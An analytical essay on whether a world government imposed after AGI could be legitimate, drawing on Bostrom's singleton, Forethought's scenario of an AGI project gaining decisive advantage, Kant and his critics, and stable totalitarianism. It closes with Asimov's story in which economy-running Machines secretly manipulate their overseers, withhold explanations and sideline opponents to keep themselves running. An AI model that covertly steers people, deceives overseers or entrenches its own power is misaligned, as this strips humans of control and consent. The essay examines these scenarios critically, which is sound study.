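# World government without consent in hopeful visions of life after AGI

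## What a world government is and what would make it legitimate

A world government is an authority that makes and enforces final decisions for the whole world, whatever it is called. Kings, popes, emperors, poets and philosophers have wanted one since ancient times, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006). The idea now appears in hopeful accounts of life after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks readers to suppose that humanity has safely developed superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task), governs it well, and lives on "cornucopian" wealth without anyone needing to work. His premise does not specify who does the governing.

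Bostrom's subject is what people would do all day in such a world, so he can reasonably assume its political problems are solved, and Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes in passing that he barely discusses them. But *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that such visions tend to describe the eventual world and skip the dangerous period before it, when it is still undecided who will hold power. Someone in these worlds has to keep the peace and distribute the wealth, and whether they have any right to do so is an old question in political philosophy.

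### Governments, singletons and decisive advantages

The phrase "world government" suggests a parliament, ministries and a flag. Power over the whole world could exist without any of them.

A de facto world government has the power of a world government without anyone having set it up as one. Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI might become one. The project's board decides what aims and rules the AGI will follow. If superintelligence quickly follows, the project's advantage over everyone else grows until the board's decisions determine what happens everywhere, without an election or treaty. The note presents this as speculative and rates a private company as the least likely kind of project to get that far, since its own government can step in and take control.

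A lead of that size is a decisive strategic advantage, which Forethought defines as one "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, since a state with enough nuclear missiles can devastate the world and still be unable to govern it. The holder need not use the advantage. An AGI project could publish its models or hand them to political leaders, but the project itself would decide whether to do so.

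"Singleton" is the broadest of these terms. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A democratic world republic and a world dictatorship would both qualify.

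A treaty regime could also qualify as a world government. If every state signed an agreement covering weapons, borders and taxes, and inspection and punishment were reliable enough that no state could break the agreement or leave it, one set of rules would prevail everywhere and nobody could overturn it. This would be true even if there were no president or capital and every country kept its own flag. A ban on a single weapon would not be enough, because it would leave out most of what matters. Bostrom's nearest example is a self-enforcing moral code whose followers favour one another, so that holdouts eventually find it in their own interest to join.

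An AI could be powerful enough that nobody could thwart its plans, yet do nothing except stop wars. Elections would continue and parliaments would still pass budgets. Bostrom suggests that its presence might be virtually undetectable in daily life. It would still be a singleton, whereas a world government would not be one if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

Bostrom argues for a singleton, provided it is a good one, because many independent powers may be unable to prevent arms races, a rush to use up the resources of space, or one group using a technological lead to take everything. But he warns that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad." Competitors may overtake a badly run state, neighbours may invade it, its citizens may emigrate, and it can imitate better-run countries. A bad singleton has none of these correctives, and with good enough surveillance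 it might last forever. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. The international relations theorist Alexander Wendt goes further and calls a world government "inevitable", according to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008). If either is right, how it is founded matters a great deal, because there may be no chance to try again.

### Power, the right to rule, and ruling well

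Suppose a company's AI disarms every army on Earth overnight, without any deaths, and then ends hunger. The company has power and has achieved excellent results, but does it have the right to give anyone orders?

Philosophers use "legitimacy" to mean the right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts it with de facto authority, where a body claims that right and enough people go along. The sociologist Max Weber used the word differently, for the belief among the ruled that their rulers are entitled to rule. Weber's sense helps explain why regimes last, but it is a poor test for a superintelligent regime, because a machine that could persuade people of anything could make them believe it was entitled to rule.

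Legitimacy also differs from good results, though philosophers dispute how far. For the philosopher Philip Pettit, a state is just if it protects its citizens from domination, which means being subject to a power that can interfere with you at will, even if it never does. It is legitimate if it imposes its order in an appropriate way. A state can have either quality without the other, so even a perfectly just order is illegitimate if somebody imposed it wrongly. Bernard Williams held that to be legitimate a state must first provide security, and must then also justify how it does so. Thomas Hobbes would have found the second requirement pointless. In his view, a conqueror whom people promise to obey is as legitimate as a sovereign they created by covenant, so long as he protects them. By that standard, the company that disarmed the world would need no further justification once people had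 promised to obey it.

### Grounds for a right to rule

Most philosophers since Hobbes have required more of a legitimate government than he did, and the oldest such requirement is actual consent, meaning agreement that people have really given. John Locke wrote that nobody can come under the political power of another "without his own consent". John Simmons, a modern follower of Locke, concedes that a state may be morally justified because having one is better than having none, but denies that it has any claim on you until you agree. David Hume raised the main objection, which is that nearly all actual states began in violence, so if legitimacy requires actual consent, practically no government has ever been legitimate.

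Locke's theory also counts tacit consent. On the usual version, people accept a country's government by continuing to live there. But staying shows agreement only where leaving is possible, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that nobody could "vote with their feet" against a world government. Tacit consent therefore requires an exit right, which is a right to leave a political order without prohibitive hardship. A government that covers the planet abolishes that right unless its founders deliberately build one in.

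Hypothetical consent is agreement people would give under stated conditions. Immanuel Kant accepted Hume's history but used the social contract as a test of whether everyone could have consented to a law. John Rawls applied a similar test to constitutions, asking whether all citizens, as reasonable and rational people, could endorse their essentials. This standard is attractive for a world authority because it doesn't require eight billion people to actually agree. A common objection is that a hypothetical contract binds no one. In a 2000 paper (abstract on PhilArchive), Cynthia Stark concedes that hypothetical consent cannot oblige anyone to obey a government, but argues that it can make the government legitimate.

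Defenders of democratic procedure judge legitimacy by how people make decisions rather than by whether they all agreed at some point. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought laws were legitimate only if citizens took an active part in justifying them. Thomas Christiano argues that only democracy publicly treats people as equals, which would give the losing side a reason to accept the result. But a vote binds only members of the voting body, and a vote can't settle who the members are because someone must first decide who can take part in it.

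The remaining possible source of legitimacy is good results. For Jeremy Bentham, a law was legitimate if it contributed to the happiness of the citizens. In Joseph Raz's subtler version, an authority is legitimate when people do better at what they already had reason to do by following its directives than by using their own judgment. Arguments for rule by the most competent, human or machine, naturally rest on this kind of view. Rawls and Jeremy Waldron object that Bentham's sort of reasoning will convince only those who stand to gain, not those who lose. Good results have also been used to justify despotism, which John Stuart Mill, despite his defence of liberty, called "a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", provided it improved them.

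The argument from results is most persuasive in an emergency. Ross Mittiga and Fabienne Peter have both asked whether undemocratic decisions can be legitimate when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is solid and the democratic process is failing. Advocates of a strong authority over AI can say that the threat is enormous, but the evidence about what to do is much less settled, and solid evidence is what would justify overriding a vote.

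For global institutions, some philosophers combine these grounds. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane would accept a body such as the World Trade Organization if it contributes to no grave injustice, no obvious alternative would do better, and it keeps to its own rules. They wrote this for institutions that regulate trade or lend money, and it seems too weak a standard for one that commands all the world's armies. Buchanan set a stricter standard for new states, which must protect basic rights, including a minimum of democracy, and must not have come about by usurpation. A lab or coalition that simply took control would fail that standard however well it governed afterwards.

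### Why a founding cannot authorise itself

A ban on usurpation assumes there is some proper way to found an authority. Constituent power is the authority of a people to found or remake its own constitution. It has to exist before the constitution that gives parliaments, courts and presidents their powers.

A constitution can authorise an act only while it is in force, so its founders cannot draw their authority from the document they are writing. They can add a clause declaring themselves entitled to write it, but only people who already accept the rest of the constitution will accept that clause.

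The authority therefore has to come from somewhere else, either an older legal order or the people themselves. If existing states create the government by ratifying a treaty under their own constitutions, its legitimacy depends on whether they had the right to give away the powers they transferred. If the people act directly, somebody has to decide who the people are. Sofia Näsström argues that this question comes before any question about the legitimacy of a government, and that neither history nor a headcount can answer it. Including everybody in a world authority does not solve the problem, because a nation that votes no can deny that humanity is a single people whose majority may bind it.

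Rawls, reading Locke, separates the consent that founds a regime from the consent by which people later join it, which leaves some room for the idea that later approval could repair a bad founding. But later approval counts for something only if people are free to refuse it and the authority would then step down, and a singleton is by definition able to prevent that.

### Six questions, put to the Security Council

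Six questions bring these problems down to particulars, and they apply to a treaty or a machine as much as to a state:

1. Who founded the authority?
2. What rules bind it?
3. Who agreed to it?
4. Who controls force?
5. Who can remove it?
6. What happens to those who refuse?

The United Nations Security Council is a good test case because it is familiar and the answers are in a public document, the United Nations Charter. Bostrom counts the League of Nations and the UN as the two most ambitious attempts so far at a limited form of world government.

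Governments founded the United Nations. The Charter's preamble opens with "We the peoples", but a few lines later the parties are "our respective Governments", whose representatives signed it in San Francisco on 26 June 1945. The Charter would take effect once China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it. Article 110 set this condition, but the Charter itself had no force until those states met it, so whatever authority the founding had came from the states.

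The UN Charter requires the Security Council to act within the Charter's purposes and principles, and it bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. That bar does not apply to enforcement measures, however, and the Council itself determines when there is a threat to the peace that calls for them. No article gives a court the power to overturn the Council's decisions. The restraint in practice is the veto. Decisions on anything other than procedure need nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can block them.

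States that joined the UN agreed to all this and promised to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Each ratified the Charter through its own constitutional process, which could mean a vote in an elected legislature or a dictator's decision. Some members also governed territories whose peoples had, in the words of Article 73, "not yet attained a full measure of self-government", and those members agreed on these peoples' behalf. States outside the UN did not agree to the Charter, but the UN is still supposed to make them follow its principles as far as peace requires.

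The UN Charter gives the Security Council no army of its own, and member states control the force it can use. They promised to make troops available when the Council calls for them, under special agreements to be negotiated later. A committee of the five permanent members' chiefs of staff, or their representatives, directs any such troops under the Council.

Nobody can remove the Security Council without the consent of its five permanent members. The ten elected members serve two-year terms and cannot be re-elected immediately, but the permanent members serve indefinitely. Amending the Charter requires a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly and ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members. The Assembly can expel a member that persistently violates the Charter's principles, but only on the Council's recommendation, which a permanent member facing expulsion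 could veto.

A state that refuses to comply may lose its trade, transport links and diplomatic relations. If the Council judges these measures inadequate, it can authorise a blockade or military action. The Charter has no article on withdrawal, and a state that left would still be subject to enforcement, as non-members are. A permanent member that refuses to comply can veto the measures against it.

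## Kant's warning against a universal monarchy and the replies to it

Under a full world government, no member could veto its own punishment the way the Security Council's permanent members can. The poet Dante wanted a universal monarch for much the same reason. He argued in the early fourteenth century that when two equal rulers quarrel, someone with authority over both has to settle the matter. He trusted the monarch to be fair because a man who possessed everything would have nothing left to covet.

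Later writers trusted treaties more than emperors. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed that the princes of Europe form a perpetual alliance, with a congress to judge their disputes and joint armies to fight any member that defied it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jean-Jacques Rousseau found the plan perfectly rational but didn't expect the princes to agree to it. He thought only a revolution could establish such a federation, and that the revolution might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages.

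Immanuel Kant shared Saint-Pierre's aim but wrote the classic argument against pursuing it through a single world power. Opponents of world government still borrow from that argument. But Kant also wrote that reason requires a world republic, and scholars disagree about how he meant to reconcile the two claims.

### Weak laws, despotism, anarchy

In a 1793 essay usually called "Theory and Practice", Kant wrote that constant war must eventually push states into a common constitution, even against their will. But a commonwealth of the whole world under one head might threaten freedom more than war does, "by leading to the most fearful despotism", as had happened more than once in states that grew too large. In that case, he argued, states must settle for a federation under laws they have agreed on. Bo Fang (2024) starts from this passage in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*.

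Kant gave his reasons two years later, in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argues that independent states are in a condition of war, even when nobody is fighting, unless a federation restrains them. He still prefers that condition to a "universal monarchy", in which one power outgrows the rest and absorbs them, because "the laws progressively lose their impact as the government increases its range". The result is "a soulless despotism", which "after crushing the germs of goodness, will finally lapse into anarchy" (H. B. Nisbet's translation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia).

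Kant doesn't argue for any of these steps at length. The weakening of laws is the easiest to picture, because in 1795 orders travelled by horse or ship, and a distant official could ignore one for months before the capital found out. It is less obvious why weak laws should lead to despotism rather than neglect, but Kant's definition of despotism suggests an answer. He calls a government despotic when the ruler carries out laws he has made himself, and so treats the public will as his private will, and republican when making the laws is separate from carrying them out. If general laws no longer bind the people who apply them, subjects are left with whatever those people choose to command.

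The final lapse into anarchy matters because someone might tolerate a world despot for the sake of peace. On Kant's account they would lose their freedom first and then the peace, presumably because a regime that has crushed public life can hold together only by force, which doesn't reach far enough either.

A soulless despotism need not be cruel. Fang points out that Kant, in "Theory and Practice", calls paternal government "the greatest despotism thinkable". Under such a government, subjects wait like children for the head of state to judge how they should be happy, and only his kindness makes him want them to be happy at all.

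Kant believed that every state, or at least its leader, would like to secure lasting peace by ruling the whole world, and that differences of language and religion stand in the way. He thought these differences also cause hatred and give states pretexts for war. But he expected that as cultures developed, they would come to agree on principles, and that lively competition between peoples, rather than their exhaustion, would sustain the resulting peace.

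### The world republic that reason requires

A few pages before the warning, in the article on relations between states, Kant seems to recommend what he goes on to fear. He argues that states, like individuals, have only one rational way out of lawlessness, which is to give up their "wild (lawless) freedom", accept binding public laws, and form a state of peoples that keeps growing until it includes everyone on Earth. But states don't want this, so Kant settles for a "negative surrogate" in place of "the positive idea of a world republic". The surrogate is a voluntary league that holds back war but might fail at any time.

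This is awkward, because Kant had written "Theory and Practice" to attack the claim that an idea can be right in theory but useless in practice. Pauline Kleingeld's *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) reports that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas concluded that Kant's own principles should have led him to a federation able to enforce its laws. Friedrich Gentz had already complained in 1800 that a voluntary league would achieve nothing. He argued that states would honour a free treaty only while none of them had both the will and the power to break it, and that they would then be at peace even without the treaty.

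Kant returned to the problem in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where he wrote that rights between states remain provisional until a universal union of states makes them definitive. But he thought that a union that grew too large could not govern itself or protect its members, and that several unions would go to war with one another. He therefore called perpetual peace an "unrealizable idea", but held that states have a duty to keep approaching it, for example through a congress where they can bring their disputes for arbitration. In *The World Republic, The State of States or The League of Nations*, Wyrębska-Đermanović (2019) attributes the contradictory readings of Kant's three texts to their vagueness.

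Kleingeld reconciles the texts by treating the league as a stage on the way to a world federation. States join it freely, even if only out of self-interest. With less war, they have more money for education and more room for political reform, so republics spread and their citizens gradually come to agree on basic principles of right. The peoples of the world may then choose to live under a federal state of states with common, enforceable laws. Kant once guessed that this would take "thousands of years". On this reading, a universal monarchy is an empire that one strong state builds by absorbing the others, and Kant's warning does not apply to a federation that states enter willingly. In support, Kleingeld notes that Kant never criticised the creation of the United States, as he should have done if he opposed any surrender of external sovereignty.

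Fang thinks this is too lenient toward world government. In the eighteenth century, "universal monarchy" could mean any supreme power entitled to intervene in every state's affairs, with or without a king. Kant also didn't think a violent founding made a state despotic, because he accepted that civil societies had usually begun in violence and still expected them to reform. According to Fang, Kant worried about how a world state would develop once it existed, even if its members had founded it voluntarily as a republic.

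Arthur Ripstein takes the passage on despotism as an attack on colonialism. *In Defence of Kant's League of States* (2010) rejects both the charge of inconsistency and the theory of stages, and argues that Kant's principles favour a voluntary league over a world state. Kleingeld holds that in 1784 Kant wanted a federation with coercive powers and later changed his mind, but Katz (2018) argues in *Kant's 'Bund'* that Kant had a voluntary one in mind all along.

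Kleingeld's reading better explains why Kant kept referring to a world republic. Fang's fits the 1793 essay better, because the despotism Kant fears there comes from a constitution that war-weary states enter without being conquered. The choice between the readings hardly matters for an imposed world authority, since Kant would object to it on either one. On Fang's reading he would object because it was likely to become despotic, and on Kleingeld's because it was imposed.

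### Whether states may be forced in

Kant thought that people may force one another into a state. In a footnote to *Toward Perpetual Peace*, he explains how a man who has done you no harm can still wrong you. If you and he share no laws or authority, his mere presence nearby takes away your security, because you have no assurance about what he will do. You may therefore demand that he either join you under common laws or leave your vicinity, and you don't need his consent. Kant held that any legal order is better than none, so even a person forced into one gains something.

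Kant denies that the same reasoning applies to neighbouring states, even though they also have no authority above them. He writes that states already have a legal constitution inside their borders, and so have "outgrown" any right of others to force them into a wider one based on those others' idea of what is right.

Kleingeld admits that the remark is cryptic and reconstructs the thought behind it. Individuals who leave a lawless condition have no legal rights to lose, but citizens of an existing state may have a good deal to lose if their state is forced into a federation. The strongest members would set the federation's terms, which could destroy a smaller republic's institutions.

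That risk would not rule out a group of decent republics forcing a brutal dictatorship to join their federation, but Kant does not permit that either. Kleingeld argues that the dictator's subjects may want to be rid of him without wanting to join this particular federation on its terms, so deciding for them would be paternalistic even if it did them good. She mentions the attempts of revolutionary France, the Soviet Union and the United States to export their versions of republicanism or democracy to populations that turned out not to want them. On this account, states have a duty to join a peaceful league, but nobody has a right to force them to.

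The philosopher Thomas Carson drew the opposite conclusion in a 1988 essay subtitled "What Kant Should Have Said". He argued that a world government doesn't need every nation's agreement, or even democracy everywhere. The great powers, or the nuclear powers, could agree on it and then compel everyone else. Kleingeld replies that the citizens of the compelled states would no longer govern themselves.

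This reply misses a weak point in Kant's exemption for states. The footnote bases the right to compel a neighbour on the threat that neighbour poses, and a country with excellent courts at home can still build a weapon that would kill everyone in the country beside it. Nor can it move away, since Kant himself observes that people on a globe cannot scatter without limit and must in the end tolerate one another as neighbours. So the argument for compulsion between states gets stronger as weapons get deadlier. Still, the threat would justify forcing a state to give up the weapon, which is much less than forcing it to accept a common government.

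### Despotism, fragile empire and the missing outside

John Rawls relied on Kant when he rejected world government in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He wrote that such a regime "would either be a global despotism or else would rule over a fragile empire", with frequent civil strife as regions and peoples tried to win their freedom. Kleingeld objects that Rawls applies Kant's reasons against empires to every kind of world government without arguing that they extend that far.

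She also sees a problem with Rawls's alternative, a confederation of independent peoples who have no reason to fight one another. Peaceful, law-abiding peoples can still disagree about important things. If the confederation can enforce its rulings, it starts to look like a federation, but if it can't, some disputes will go unsettled.

The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz distrusted governments in general, so he also distrusted world government. He expected it to develop its own interests, as any national government does, and to pursue them at the expense of states' freedom.

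Michael Walzer's objection would apply even to a benign world state. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, he argues that some cultures and most orthodox religions can survive only with a degree of separation that a global state wouldn't permit. He adds that people's values are too diverse for any single agent to pursue them all, whether that agent is an enlightened despot, a communist vanguard or a global state, and he calls the dream of such an agent "a delusion".

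Hannah Arendt went further in her essay "Karl Jaspers: Citizen of the World?". She thought a single sovereign that held all the means of violence on Earth would be a tyranny and would also end politics, which depends on plurality and on powers that limit one another. In her view, a citizen is one among other citizens in a country among other countries, which a "citizen of the world" could not be because there would be no other countries.

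Arendt's argument depends partly on how one defines politics. City councils have real politics without armies, and a world state might contain thousands of councils and hundreds of parliaments. But a council that the central government can dissolve at will does not limit that government the way another country does.

### Federalists, Tännsjö and Wendt

World government had its widest following among scientists and campaigners just after the Second World War. Albert Einstein argued in 1946 that it should have a clear constitution, approved by governments and nations, and sole control of offensive weapons. The United World Federalists, founded in 1947, wanted to turn the United Nations into a federation that could control armaments and settle disputes by law. The movement's most influential book was Emery Reves's *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945). Reves compared the nation-state to the Bastille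 and thought it made no difference whether the jailers were conservative, liberal or socialist.

Kant's objection to forcing states into a federation would not apply to one they had approved. But the federalists needed the Soviet Union's approval, and the Soviet government regarded their plans as attempts to impose American capitalism on the world. Some campaigners, led by Clarence Streit, decided to begin with the democracies alone. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr sympathised with the goal but doubted the timing. He thought humanity lacked the social cohesion to support a common government, which would therefore have to rule by authoritarian means. Kant had a similar fear, though he based it on weak laws rather than weak loyalty.

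In *Global Democracy* (2008), the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö calls for a world parliament elected by the world's people and a government answerable to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he doesn't believe that voluntary cooperation can deal with war, injustice or environmental damage, and he also rejects sharing sovereignty between a world body and national governments. If the world body had the last word on the climate and national governments had the last word on energy, someone would have to decide whether a proposal to close every coal plant was a climate question or an energy question. If the world body could decide and enforce its answer, it would be sovereign. If it couldn't, Tännsjö says, states would be back in the lawless condition they were trying to leave.

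Thomas Pogge would give states the final say in some areas and a world authority the final say in others, and he evidently thinks this arrangement can last. Europe offers him some support. Germany's constitutional court and the European Union's Court of Justice both claim the final say on the limits of the Union's powers, and the Union has lived with the disagreement for decades. But its member states have little wish to fight one another, and Tännsjö's argument concerns cases where somebody refuses to give way. Tännsjö's parliament could satisfy Kant's demand that lawmakers be separate from the ruler who carries out the laws, but it would not solve the problem of a nation that never agreed to let the world's majority outvote it.

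Alexander Wendt predicts a world state more than he recommends one. His 2003 argument starts from the desire of people and groups to be recognised as equals. Those who are denied recognition fight for it. As weapons and other technology improve, fighting becomes more damaging and larger states become possible. Wendt argues that even the great powers will eventually find it safer to accept a common authority than to keep refusing recognition to enemies who can hurt them. He named al-Qaeda and North Korea as examples of smaller powers acquiring the means to hurt great powers. In his account, the process stops only when a world state recognises and protects everyone, because until then somebody still has a reason to fight.

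Wendt's world state would be looser than the one Kant feared. Its members would settle conflicts peacefully, defend any victim together, and accept binding decisions about the collective use of force. They could keep their own armies, economies, cultures and local politics. The state would not need a single leader whose decisions are final.

In Wendt's account, the strong give way because the weak are becoming dangerous. His prediction could fail if technology allowed one government to watch and disarm everyone else. That government could refuse recognition and lose little, and the process would stop long before everyone had equal standing. Daniel Deudney, whose work on nuclear weapons Wendt drew on, now rejects a top-down world state as impractical and proposes a system in which states restrain one another.

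Kai Nielsen thought a world state might be unnecessary by the time it became possible, because powerful governments that were willing to share wealth fairly and give up the right to wage war could do so without one. Wendt replies that goodwill needs to be backed by enforcement, because an outlaw state or group can always appear.

Critics such as B. S. Chimni argue that the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization already form the beginnings of a global state. This emerging state, they say, serves rich countries and the owners of capital, and takes decisions away from poorer states without their effective participation. These bodies are far from commanding the world's armies, but if Chimni is right, a world authority could grow out of loan conditions and trade rules without anybody proposing one.

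### A tyranny that lasts

In a chapter on totalitarianism, excerpted on the economics website Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He warns that people who turn to world government to prevent other global catastrophes could be preparing the way for a totalitarian one.

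In his highlights from the same chapter on Econlib (2005), he begins by observing that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao Zedong's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. The successors in both countries could see richer and freer societies abroad, but under a world regime there would be no foreign societies to see.

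*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the death toll of twentieth-century totalitarianism at over 100 million. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, nevertheless ranks the risk of such a regime below the most urgent problems because the regime would have to take several unlikely steps. It would first have to dominate much of the world, either by conquest or by taking control of a great power or a world government. Anyone who captured an existing world government would not need to conquer the world. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, puts the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two at far less than 50% even if a world government is established, but argues that a much smaller risk is reason enough to hesitate.

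These figures are guesses, as Caplan says of his own. They also can't settle the matter alone. A world government that prevented nuclear war might remove more risk than it added, so someone would have to estimate both.

### Kant's premises without human administrators

Kant's first premise depends on human officials. If AI systems administered the planet, applied the same statute in Lima and Lagos at the same moment, and reported any official who ignored it, laws would no longer weaken with distance. Fang already accepts that technology can make a very large state governable, and attributes Kant's doubts to his limited historical experience. Kant's 1797 argument that an enormous union could not protect its members fails for the same reason.

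This is less reassuring than it sounds, because in Kant's sequence the weakness that makes the despotism soulless also helps to bring it down. If orders reach everywhere and officials always obey them, the despotism no longer contains the cause of its own collapse. Of Rawls's two possibilities, a fragile empire and a global despotism, only the despotism remains. A ruler that didn't age also wouldn't be removed by natural death, as Stalin and Mao were.

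A defender could answer that there is no reason to expect despotism if laws never weaken, and that machines might apply public laws more impartially than any civil service has. But whether a government is despotic in Kant's sense depends on who makes the laws, not on how well they are administered. Kant mocked the poet Alexander Pope's line that the best-administered government is the best. He replied that Titus and Marcus Aurelius were excellent emperors, but they were succeeded by Domitian and Commodus, whom a good constitution would have kept out.

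Another of Kant's premises, from 1784, is that people need a master because they abuse their freedom, but any master they find will be a human being who needs a master too. A machine might not share our appetite for power, but somebody would still have to decide what it was for, and that person would be the human master Kant worried about.

Fang argues that public life would keep decaying however good the technology became. Kant relied on subjects to force rulers into reform by arguing in public, but Fang doubts that people would keep arguing about decisions so abstract and so far from their own lives. He also expects rulers to exploit any new technology sooner than citizens would. He cites research showing that people take part less in larger communities, but that research compared municipalities, and in many countries turnout is higher in national elections than in local ones. The Cato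 Institute similarly objects that voters already know too little about national politics and would know even less about a world government's. Machines could explain policy to anyone who asked, but one voter among billions would still have little reason to ask.

The objection that a world government would leave people nowhere to flee gets stronger as administration improves. Runaways, smugglers and religious dissenters have often lived in places that an empire claimed but could not police, and perfect administration would leave no such places.

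Kant wrote in 1786 that the danger of war was the only thing still moderating despotism. He reasoned that a state needs wealth to be strong, and people produce wealth only if they have some freedom, so a ruler with dangerous neighbours has to allow some. Fang points out that a world state, having no rivals, would lack this pressure. But this argument depends on wealth coming from human enterprise. If machines produced it, even a ruler with powerful rivals could do without free subjects. Rival states would still provide the other correctives Bostrom listed, such as somewhere to emigrate.

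Defenders of a world state have a better reply on variety than they had in Kant's time. Nancy Kokaz argues that local communities may need a global state to protect them from the homogenising effects of global capitalism. Machine administrators could also keep separate laws for each locality and sect, which no empire has had enough staff to do, and some recent writers propose many kinds of society under one enforcer. But a community in such a world could keep its schools and religion only as long as the enforcer allowed, which would still be domination in Pettit's terms.

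## Rule by benevolent machines in Asimov and Banks

Kant worried that people could find only human masters. In Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) and Iain M. Banks's *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), machines fill that role, and they are far more capable than the people they look after and, on the whole, kind. Asimov's machines secretly steer a world state, while Banks's world has no state and everyone knows that machines run the places they live in. Both writers assume nearly everything a defender of such rule could want, which makes it easier to see what, if anything, is missing when nobody has agreed to it.

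### Four errors in a perfect economy

"The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's book, takes place in 2052. Earth has four Regions instead of nations, and a Machine plans each Region's economy. The Machines are robots, so they obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. Engineers used an artificial brain to design a more complicated one and repeated this for ten steps, so nobody can check a Machine's reasoning any more. People follow the Machines' advice anyway, because it has ended unemployment and famine.

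Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed small errors in the economy. World Steel has produced 20,000 tons too much, the Mexican Canal is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain are producing too little, and a food plant at Tientsin in China is laying people off. Byerley fears that the system is breaking down and that war will follow. When he asked a Machine to explain the steel figures, it replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." He then toured the Regions, and he tells Susan Calvin, a psychologist of robots, what he found.

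The administrator of the Eastern Region wasn't worried about Tientsin. The East feeds itself on some two thousand strains of yeast, and he expected a little waste because tastes change. The waste was less than a tenth of a percent of output, although that was up to a hundred times the figure in the Machine's first years. He also mentioned Rama Vrasayana, who ran an iodine plant until a more efficient competitor opened in the same city and put him out of business. The Machine had permitted the new plant but never warned Vrasayana to modernise or merge. Vrasayana now works for the competitor as an engineer, with less pay and responsibility.

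The canal was late because of a cave-in. When officials ran engineer Francisco Villafranca's data through the Machine again, the answer differed from the one he had used. He insisted that the Machine had given him a different answer the first time, turned down a demotion and quit. At Almaden, the European administrator suspected that the mines' Northern owners had stopped consulting the Machine, and she was pleased that they were selling to a group of Spaniards. The Northern administrator ruled out false data because a Machine rejects any figure that is inconsistent with the rest of its data, such as an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa.

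Byerley concludes that people must be getting correct answers and ignoring them. He suspects members of the Society for Humanity, an association of powerful men who resent taking orders from Machines. Its members include Vrasayana, Villafranca, five directors of World Steel and at least one man connected with the mines. Byerley plans to outlaw the Society, remove its members from responsible posts, and make applicants for those posts swear that they don't belong to it. He admits that this means giving up some civil liberties.

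Calvin tells him that the plan will fail because nobody can disobey a Machine. It learns how much each executive tends to ignore it and adjusts its answers so that they still do what it wanted. Any mistakes in the economy are ones the Machines intend. They have widened the First Law from protecting each human being to protecting humanity. Losing the Machines would disrupt the economy more than anything else, which would harm humanity, so they protect themselves by moving their enemies out of positions of influence as gently as they can. They won't explain this because the explanation would hurt people's pride and make them unhappy.

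Calvin can't prove any of this, and she calls it a guess based on a lifetime's experience with robots. The evidence fits Byerley's theory about as well as hers, since people who ignored good advice would also do badly. Comparing the four Machines wouldn't help, because each one's calculations assume that the others are perfect, and a fault in one would spread to all. Byerley asks how they can take a chance on her being right, and she answers that they must.

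Calvin doesn't know where the Machines are taking humanity. She says the best life for people might be a pastoral one, or a caste system, or anarchy, and the Machines would move towards it "preferably without telling us". Byerley protests that this means humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of the climate, the economy and the fortunes of war. But the climate has no plans and doesn't resist farmers who dig wells against a drought, whereas the Machines act against anyone who might get rid of them.

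The Society for Humanity still exists when the story ends, but its members are losing their positions one by one. Byerley's ban would have been harsher, but it would have been public, so the members could have argued against it in the Congress and would have known who had ruined them. Under the Machines, they have nobody to complain to. If Calvin is right, Villafranca was probably telling the truth about his canal when his superiors thought he was refusing to admit a mistake. Bystanders seem to be harmed as well, since Asimov never connects the workers who lost their jobs at Tientsin with the Society.

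### How the Federation began

Asimov has Calvin describe the founding of his world state in a few sentences. After the last world war the Earth had become too small for nations, and over many years they grouped themselves into Regions. In 2044 the Regions formed a Federation and Byerley became the first World Co-ordinator. Calvin credits robots with the whole change. She doesn't mention a treaty, a referendum, or any country that wanted to stay out.

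She does say that the Machines were already running the world by 2044. The Federation's founders were therefore creating offices that the economy hardly needed, and the Eastern administrator calls his own job largely a sinecure. Byerley says that no Machine can enforce its orders. Since the Machines formally only give advice, they are a de facto world government much like the one Bostrom imagined, which people might never detect.

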